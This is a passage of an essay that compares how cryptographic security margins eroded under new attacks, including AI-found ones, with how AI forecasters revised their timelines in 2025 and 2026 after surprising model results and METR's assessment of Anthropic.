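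A tenfold reduction in the computation needed for an attack removes 3.3 bits of security. Attackers would need more than eleven such reductions in a row to break a 2,048-bit key with the computation used for the 2020 record. Without those reductions, they would need much more hardware. But Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organizations that own large numbers of graphics processors.

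Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break RSA have fallen faster. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would let a large enough quantum computer break RSA, so cryptographers estimate how many *qubits*, the machine's basic units, an attack would take. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under one million qubits running for less than a week. He assumed the same error rates and speed as before, so the reduction came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. It was partly a trade of time for size, since the smaller machine would run for up to 21 times as long. But quantum engineers find size the hardest to achieve, so the trade brings the attack closer.

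In 2026 the company Oratomic estimated that breaking P-256 would take roughly 10,000 qubits. P-256 is an *elliptic-curve* method that protects much of the web and relies on a different mathematical problem from RSA. According to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026), the machine would use neutral atoms, which need only three or four physical qubits for each error-corrected one, compared with about 1,000 for some other designs. Oratomic's estimate can't be compared directly with Gidney's because the target and the hardware both differ. Google had also improved the quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic curves, but published only a proof that the algorithm exists. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, concluded that quantum code-breaking could arrive well before the usual estimates of 2035 or later. Google and Cloudflare now aim to finish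 replacing vulnerable methods by 2029.

### Single papers that removed many bits

In 2016 a paper by Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu reduced the safety margin of cryptography based on *pairing-friendly curves*. These are elliptic curves with an extra operation, useful for combining many signatures into one and for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The operation also gives an attacker a second route, through a problem in ordinary modular arithmetic. Designers had sized the most popular curves so that both routes would take about $2^{128}$ operations. Kim and Barbulescu found a faster version of the number field sieve for the second route, and later estimates for the same curves were roughly $2^{100}$ to $2^{110}$ operations.

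Nobody broke a key, and designers could restore the margin with larger curves. The cryptocurrency Zcash chose a 381-bit curve in 2017 to replace its 254-bit one. The same year, Ethereum built support for the older 254-bit curve into its rules, and many programs came to depend on it.

A September 2026 attack on RSA removed a similar number of bits. It works against "raw" RSA, in which a device signs any number it receives without first adding fixed data (padding). Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports the estimates, which come from researchers at UC San Diego and the French institute Inria.

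| RSA key length | Security level before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| 2,048 bits | 112 | 90 | 22 |
| 3,072 bits | 128 | 105 | 23 |
| 4,096 bits | 144 | 119 | 25 |

The security loss grows with key length, so tests on short keys would have understated the loss for long ones, much as small training runs understate an AI advance whose benefit grows with scale. The losses in bits are also rough estimates. For a 1,024-bit key, a loss of 15 bits should mean that the attack takes 33,000 times less work than factoring. Root.cz's *RSA je méně bezpečná, než se myslelo* gives 1,380 processor-years for the attack and 500,000 to a million for factoring, a difference of only 360 to 720 times. Some of the discrepancy probably arises because the conventional 80-bit rating is a round number.

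The attacker must also get the device to sign an enormous number of chosen values, and most systems use padding, which in September seemed to limit the danger. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with researchers from the same two institutions, showed that padding stops helping if an attacker controls about half or more of the signed block. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports a 1,600-fold improvement over the best known attack on 1,024-bit keys, equivalent to nearly 11 bits, and no threat to keys of 2,048 bits or more.

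HAWK, a candidate signature method in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cryptographic standards much of the world follows, lost more of its safety margin. Experts had been free to attack it since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack in about 60 hours. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work needed for an attack fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ for the smaller of HAWK's two main versions, and from $2^{288}$ to $2^{182}$ for the larger. Both remained impractical to attack, but the HAWK team, which had known of the result privately since June, withdrew the method about 17 hours after the announcement, according to qtonicquantum. QNu Labs, a security vendor, puts the computing cost of finding the attack at roughly $100,000 and says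 the researcher who ran the model was not a specialist in this kind of mathematics.

### Collapse

Larger keys would have made up for all the losses so far, though the algorithms would have run more slowly. Larger keys could not make SIKE, another candidate in a NIST competition, secure. NIST had moved it to a fourth round of review in early July 2022. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

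SIKE's designers rated its smallest version as about as hard to break as a 128-bit cipher, and its largest as about as hard as a 256-bit one. Breaking the largest version should therefore have taken about $2^{128}$ times as much work, but with the new attack it took only about 20 times as much, 21 hours instead of one. Other researchers soon made the attack much faster.

The attack on SIKE relied mainly on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before cryptographers proposed the method SIKE used. That method required each user to publish extra information about their secret, and Christophe Petit gave some warning in 2017 when he showed that this information could be used to break unusual variants. The proposed versions kept their ratings because his attack didn't work on them. Those ratings were correct under the definition of security level, which is based on the best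 known attack, but they didn't indicate how likely a better attack was.

Some claimed attacks turned out not to work. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a fast quantum algorithm for the lattice problems behind the main alternatives to RSA, and other researchers found a fatal error eight days later. Daniel Simon made a similar claim in 2026. On August 15 three researchers proved that his algorithm could not work even with a repaired analysis, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). An organization that abandoned lattices as soon as either claim appeared would have made an expensive and unnecessary change.

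### The lattice papers of November 2026

*Post-quantum cryptography* runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. NIST's two main standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of finding certain short distances in *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both standards use *structured* lattices, whose repeating pattern makes keys smaller but may help an attacker.

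On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices by an unreleased Claude model. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. For problems of practical size, though, such an algorithm can be much worse. Here is an invented example, with an old attack costing $2^{n/4}$ and a new one costing $2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$:

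| Problem size $n$ | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | $2^{256}$ | $2^{1000}$ |
| 8,192 | $2^{2048}$ | $2^{2197}$ |
| 16,384 | $2^{4096}$ | $2^{2744}$ |

The new attack outperforms the older one only at sizes where neither is feasible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of 21 outside cryptographers, reached the same conclusion about Anthropic's algorithm. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, said that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions of the two standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

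Designers can strengthen a structured lattice by making each repeating block larger or by using more blocks. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* explains that the new attack makes enlarging the blocks much less effective than people had thought. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA also escape the attack because they use more blocks instead and keep the block size fixed at 256. The review group still expects somebody to improve the attack soon. There are also new non-quantum attacks on structured lattices, which are only slightly faster than exponential and build on an unrelated result by OpenAI.

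The security level of ML-KEM in bits is unchanged, because the new attack requires more computing resources than the old ones. But Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The security level in bits does not reflect these changes in confidence. In its announcement, which thezvi quotes at length in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the company still ranks the two standards among the strongest public-key methods available.

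The case for ML-KEM also rested on arguments beyond its estimated bits of security. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, quotes an argument from June for using ML-KEM without a second method as backup. One reason was that no known attack exploited the structure of its lattices at the sizes in use, which is still true. Another was a theorem that links breaking ML-KEM, at very large sizes, to solving the hardest structured-lattice problems. This second reason is now weaker, at least against quantum computers, because some of those problems have turned out to be easier than people believed.

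### What officials have left unnamed

Two days after the papers appeared, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it was unclear at first whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers. In separate guidance, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to remove several unapproved methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them. It suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap where no upgrade is possible yet.

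The NSA also spoke of a "significant threat", which seemed to contradict the joint statement. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues that the two warnings concern different questions. Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, so a method that is safe today may already be too weak for information that must stay secret for years.

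On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also called for reassessing how much longer the older methods can protect data. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that the agency promised an earlier retirement schedule but gave no new dates.

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the government's warning concerned weaknesses they had separately found while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and haven't said which systems are affected or how many bits of security were lost. A day later, Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography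 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) repeated a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research.

Outsiders suspect that the affected method is P-256, the elliptic-curve method in Oratomic's estimate. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that the cryptographers Alfred Menezes and Filippo Valsorda both pointed to it. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificates, the documents that prove a website's identity, if the authority behind them signs with a P-256 key. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from P-256. Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) reports that Mozilla had not seen the findings but understood that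 there had been a substantial advance in non-quantum attacks. None of this confirms that P-256 is the affected method, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi saw no sign that the browser makers believed there was a practical break.

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their methods secret, but their deadlines are informative. Both companies moved the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had just responded to the lattice papers by keeping its 2031 target for high-priority systems. The two companies know the most about the weaknesses and are in the greatest hurry, though they can also move faster than a whole country and have reputations to protect.

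### What protected users

Spare bits of security can keep a system safe when an attack weakens its algorithm without fully breaking it. After the September attack, a system that needs 112 bits of security and uses raw RSA would still have had 119 with 4,096-bit keys, but only 105 with 3,072-bit keys. A reserve of 30 bits would have covered the losses on pairing-friendly curves and on raw RSA, but not the 42 bits that the smaller main version of HAWK lost. The review group now recommends the highest security level that each application can support. By comparison, Anthropic's old 6× buffer was equivalent to 2.6 bits.

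No number of spare bits would have saved SIKE. To guard against such breaks, cryptographers also combine unrelated methods. In a *hybrid*, two computers derive their shared key from two methods, so an attacker has to break both. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic, combined with X25519, an established elliptic-curve method. When SIKE was broken three years later, X25519 still protected any traffic an eavesdropper had recorded during the test. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)* recommends a hybrid for ML-KEM too, as the safer choice in case an unexpected breakthrough defeats it. NIST has also selected HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup in case lattice-based methods such as ML-KEM fail.

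If two methods each have a 5% chance of being broken within some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both are broken is 0.25%. Independence has become harder to assume because one AI model can attack, in the same month, problems that different mathematicians used to study separately. In one week of 2026, the public learned of new results against structured lattices and of unnamed weaknesses in older methods. Nobody has shown a practical break of either half of the usual hybrid, but the chance of losing both is probably higher than multiplying their separate chances suggests.

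The ability to replace a cryptographic method quickly, known as *crypto-agility*, limits the damage when a safety margin disappears. In MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler proposes judging organizations by how fast they can respond when recommendations change. Chrome's P-256 deadline gives websites just over three months, even though the affected certificate authorities signed 27.5% of new certificates in November, according to one count that Infobae cites. Chrome can set such a short deadline because websites already renew their certificates often and a browser can update itself.

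Hardware is harder to change. According to MeriTalk, the NSA wants new equipment to have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. The agency gives priority to the built-in keys a device uses to check its own software, because these may be impossible to update after purchase. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the agency as treating replaceability as at least as important as strength.

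**Retirement dates** make organizations begin before an attack exists. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the timing to an inequality. If data must stay secret for $x$ years, replacement takes $y$ years and a successful attack is $z$ years away, an organization is already late when

$$x+y>z$$

If data must stay secret for ten years and replacing the encryption takes five, an attack 12 years away is already a problem. A US order from June 2026 requires agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, and everything else by 2035. NIST's promise of an earlier schedule shows that such dates need revision too. But agencies that began listing their vulnerable systems in June could at least start from that list in December.

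### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Cryptographers can use enormous margins because a longer key adds far more work for attackers than for defenders. Doubling an RSA key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits makes each signature several times slower, but multiplies the computation needed for the known attacks by about $2^{32}$, or four billion. An AI capability threshold can't be raised by changing a number in a standard. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold depends on biology, the novice and what else is available. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, can raise it somewhat. A developer who wants a larger margin usually has to stop earlier and give up useful capability.

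The amount of computation an attack requires is also much better defined than danger. Two cryptographers can disagree by ten bits about that amount and still agree on what would count as success, and anyone can check a claimed factorization by multiplying the factors. There is no such check for a claim that a model is a factor of six below a dangerous level. Testers would need a measure of danger, a way to convert it into compute, and some confidence that the conversion will still hold under the next training method.

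Academic cryptographers also have more reason than AI developers to reveal an advance. An academic who breaks a scheme gains most by publishing, which lets the designers withdraw it, as HAWK's did, while an AI developer who finds a better training method gains most by using it quietly. Since 2026, some advances in cryptography have been kept secret too. Google has withheld its quantum algorithm, and OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld their new attacks. Anyone choosing a key size today must therefore allow for existing attacks that they cannot examine.

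## How have AI forecasts changed when surprising results arrived?

Cryptographers can usually recalculate a security level soon after someone publishes a better attack. AI forecasters have no formula for updating their estimates, so when a model surprises them, they must judge how much sooner to expect a dangerous one. Several have published dated forecasts, revised them and explained why, so we can check how much each surprise changed their forecasts and whether the surprise came from a new algorithm, faster progress in general or a change in measurement.

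### Two forecasts from before ChatGPT

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote the best-known early forecast, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, in 2020. It concerned transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her median arrival date was about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. In August 2022 she moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%.

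She changed her forecast because larger networks had kept improving without a major counterexample and some abilities had arrived surprisingly fast, not because of any single algorithm. She also had a more specific and somewhat lower threshold for transformative AI in mind than before, so part of the ten-year shift came from a change in what she was forecasting.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every two to three years. Ho and colleagues later estimated that it halved every eight months for language models. Over a decade, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation 16-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold. Whitfill showed problems with the later estimate, but even a much slower rate would have brought Cotra's forecast dates forward considerably.

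AI models reached about 50% on the MATH benchmark roughly three years earlier than forecasters expected. In 2021, when the best model scored about 7%, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organized a forecasting contest with cash prizes. Forecasters expected a top score of about 13% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025. Around June 30, 2022, Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%.

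Google got there by combining several known methods. It further trained PaLM, an existing 540-billion-parameter model that scored 8.8%, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It also prompted the model to write out its steps, and together these changes raised the score to 33.6%. Sampling many answers to each question and taking the most common one raised it to 50.3%. A forecaster who knew about all these methods in 2021 could still have missed the result, because somebody had to combine them on a model that large.

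### Two shocks that shrank

OpenAI announced results for o3, its second reasoning model, in December 2024. Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that the results were well beyond what people had anticipated, but that the release came slowly and disappointed users who had seen them. People who revised their forecasts on the day of the announcement were reacting to a demonstration that nobody outside OpenAI could repeat.

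Another surprise came a month later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched many of o1's results. DeepSeek had already said that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27, 2025, and many people concluded that DeepSeek had found a far cheaper way to build frontier models.

Dario Amodei argued that month, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that V3 was roughly on the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the leading US models, which were up to a year old. On those estimates, a model with V3's abilities should cost about an eighth as much as the US models did, without any breakthrough. Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing for export controls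 on chips, so he had reasons to play down the result, but readers can check his arithmetic.

How large DeepSeek-V3's efficiency gain looks depends on which older model it is compared with. Meta's Llama 3.1 came out five months before V3 and took about 11 times as much training compute for similar or lower scores. If efficiency triples each year, an 11-fold saving should take more than two years. But Meta used an ordinary transformer, while DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design, as other companies already did, so the comparison with Llama 3.1 overstates the real improvements DeepSeek's engineers made.

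DeepSeek published its recipe for reasoning training, and a fairly simple version worked, which was the more lasting news. This changed estimates of how many developers could build reasoning models, but it gave forecasters much less reason to revise when they expected the best model to cross a capability threshold.

### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

Reasoning training raised expectations for the following year. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought in early 2025 that developers might scale it up fast enough for models to reach an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of between two and three hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. His probability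 for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

Greenblatt moved his forecast later even though progress hadn't slowed. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. He revised because he had expected even more progress, and because the data also fitted a one-time jump from o3 followed by ordinary growth. He now thought full automation before 2028 would probably need a large breakthrough that broke the trend.

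A few months later he reversed himself, and in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 just below 30%. That is the same deadline as the start of 2029, so his estimate had fallen by two-fifths and then nearly doubled within about a year and a quarter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, and Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. He had also seen AI agents do programming projects that would take people months, as long as software could easily check the work.

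Part of Greenblatt's error was underestimating how much longer time horizons would be on such easily checked projects than on METR's tasks. He had expected them to be about four times as long, but now put the ratio at around 20 and thought it could be well above 100. An agent that can test its own work can keep correcting mistakes, and a benchmark of shorter or less checkable tasks would not have shown how much more it could do as a result. This made the safety margin look larger than it was, at least for this kind of work.

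Many others went through the same reversal. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Wiblin (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and expected useful ones to take a decade. Two months later, Karpathy was describing them as a powerful alien tool. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had removed any of the supposed obstacles in between, such as models' inability to keep learning after training. Developers had used more data, compute and reinforcement learning.

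Steady improvement can look like a breakthrough when a task has many steps, say 100, and an error in any one of them can ruin the result.

| Chance of failing at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |

Wiblin attributes the sudden popularity of coding agents to falling error rates. Halving an agent's error rate per step twice takes it from nearly useless to fairly useful. Users notice the change within weeks, even though the error rate may have been falling at the same pace all along. Wiblin adds that the ECI showed fast progress throughout the months when people thought AI was stalling.

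Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for the acceleration more formally. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. This is the best evidence that one kind of algorithm changed the trend. It was published nineteen months after the first reasoning model came out.

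### The Mythos jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. On AECI, the company's capability index, the model scored about 161, roughly 8 points above Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

Anthropic published two estimates of how much faster its models' scores were rising. If the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, but this estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos.

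*Over eight months of progress in two* used a threefold speedup, near the middle of the range, and calculated what would follow if it lasted. Time horizons had been doubling about every three months, so they would now double every month. The essay converted the jump in AECI into a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos. If horizons then doubled monthly, they would reach more than five years of human work by the end of 2026. The author thought this scenario unlikely and suspected that Mythos was an outlier.

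METR's measurement of an early version supported that caution, since even the top of its interval, 55 hours, fell well short of 87.

Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7. The company had fitted a line through its best models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the normal error. The old trend seemed to have returned.

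But Opus 4.7's score couldn't settle the question, because Mythos apparently belonged to a new and larger class of model, while Opus 4.7 was the next version of a smaller one. The score showed that whatever Anthropic had done for Mythos had not yet improved its other models. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research but gave no details, and outsiders guessed that a larger training run had contributed. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell.

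The essay's full range of speedups, from 1.86 to 4.28, now looks more accurate than its headline scenario, since METR's later estimate of 1.9 is just above the bottom of that range. Treating Mythos as noise would have been about as wrong as expecting a doubling every month.

### The AI Futures Project in April

The AI Futures Project, known best for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses an explicit model to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones, and publishes revised dates several times a year. One milestone is an automated coder, AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

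The forecasters gave several reasons besides new models. METR had replaced its set of tasks in January, and the new set showed a faster trend. Recent models, including Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. The forecasters had also reanalyzed older data. For these reasons, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Separately, Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the task length at which he required an 80% success rate from three years to one.

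To see roughly how much each change matters, suppose the best model succeeds at one-hour tasks 80% of the time and a work-year is 2,000 hours.

| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year tasks, doubling every 5.5 months | 12.6 | 69 months |
| Three-year tasks, doubling every 4 months | 12.6 | 50 months |
| One-year tasks, doubling every 4 months | 11.0 | 44 months |

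The faster trend shortens the timeline by 19 months here, and the lower bar shortens it by 6. Kokotajlo's actual date moved by less than the total, partly because the project's model already includes AI speeding up the later stages. The 19 months reflect both new models and METR's new tasks, but they can't be divided neatly between the two because the forecasters used both to arrive at one number.

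### What METR found at Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5. METR's staff worked with the company from August 12 to October 29. They reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Overall, they judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

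Scores from three unreleased Anthropic models made Mythos look like the start of faster progress. Someone who looked only at public models could instead see a single jump at Mythos, with ordinary progress before and after it, as thezvi points out. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the three models after Mythos, in July, around the end of August and around the end of September.

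METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions extra hiring as one possible cause. People at Anthropic told METR that AI helped mostly as an assistant and rarely made important contributions alone.

Employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because it came from a quick Slack poll and because one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. There is no agreed way to convert one into the other. In April, Greenblatt had estimated that a fourfold productivity gain would speed up overall progress about 1.75 times, while Anthropic had thought a twofold speedup would require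 a gain of about 40 times. If each conversion follows a power law, a 12-fold gain would speed up progress 2.7 times on Greenblatt's figures and 1.6 times on Anthropic's. METR's estimate of the part of the speedup due to AI is closer to the 1.6 figure, though the employees' 12-fold estimate may well be too high.

METR also listed reasons why it could be wrong. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast. But further automation could speed up progress beyond anything in the data. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work.

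### The November revision

Five days later, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027. It defines this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather depend on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

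The project calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. This figure follows almost directly from METR's, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November 2026 had been under 4% in the project's most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's settings. By this measure, progress was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario most readers had considered extreme.

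A forecaster should doubt a model that gave less than a 4% chance to something that then happened. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion, and in the meantime they tried simpler methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI handles at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
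| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's model that match METR's 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic. If the company's recent progress was only a spurt, several of these methods would be wrong at once.

The result also depends on which value in METR's range is correct. At the low end, progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, so it would not be very surprising. At the high end, the factor would be about 2.6, and the November dates might be too late.

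### Was it a catch-up?

According to Xataka, the material Anthropic removed from METR's public report included forecasts for future models and a breakdown of progress by compute, data and algorithms. That breakdown would have shown whether one new method was responsible for the progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as the right choice.

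The blogger nostalgebraist explains the change without a feedback loop, attributing it to reasoning training, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. Anthropic's index would then have risen slowly while OpenAI was already benefiting, and quickly once Anthropic followed. METR's own remark about a slow baseline is compatible with this explanation. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist Ramez Naam likewise attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

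The public scores give some support to the catch-up explanation. If Anthropic was only catching up, the best score from any company should show less acceleration than Anthropic's own. That best score, as tracked by Epoch AI, rose by about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at about the same rate from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Splitting the period at GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 instead gives 13 points a year before and 18 after. The acceleration across the industry was therefore between zero and about 40%, depending on which of the two models marks the split.

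Late adoption fits other numbers less well. Anthropic's scores had been rising by 14 to 16 points a year before the speedup, about as fast as the public frontier in the reasoning era, so its baseline wasn't obviously slow. When OpenAI introduced reasoning training, its scores rose at 25 points a year for only seven months, from GPT-4o to o1, and then at 11 a year from o1 to GPT-5. METR's estimate implies about 29 points a year at Anthropic, sustained for twelve months. The two indices aren't quite the same. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's contains more advanced mathematics. Still, late adoption probably explains only part of the acceleration.

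The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic has grown faster because it started reasoning training late, its growth should fall back toward the industry's rate once it has used up the easy gains. If AI is doing more and more of the research, growth should stay high or rise. Either result should be visible in internal scores by mid-2027, when the AI Futures Project's earlier dates arrive.

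### Can the feedback loop carry itself?

Naam's second objection applies even if METR is right about the speedup. He uses figures from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for badly specified tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long.

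A model that can work for only 16 minutes may still be a very good assistant, so Naam's figures don't contradict METR's. They are harder to reconcile with a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027. For a model at OpenAI to do month-long tasks at the same success rate by the end of that year, the length of task it can do would have to double more than nine times in under fourteen months, or about once every six weeks. In April, Kokotajlo estimated a doubling every four months on benchmark tasks.

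Naam also argues, in an essay for the blog Noahpinion, that AI's contribution to its own improvement is too weak to run away. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Let $r$ be the further progress that one unit of progress produces through better AI researchers. That further progress produces more in turn, and the total is

$$1+r+r^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}\qquad\text{if } r<1$$

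In this simple version, a loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has an $r$ between 0.1 and 0.2, so each unit of progress eventually yields between 1.11 and 1.25 units. Progress is faster than it would be without AI, but it doesn't explode. If $r$ reaches 1, total progress grows without limit. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The value of $r$ can also change as models improve, and Anthropic removed the evidence that would help most in estimating it.

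People who expected an acceleration disagreed about how far to revise their forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. He also thinks many of them were correcting for months of ignoring what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about themselves. If so, much of the November revision was overdue, and METR's report mainly affected when it happened.

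A broader panel gives much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (forecasters with strong records) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Lifland and his colleagues give probabilities between 35% and 65% that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, a similar milestone, before 2028.

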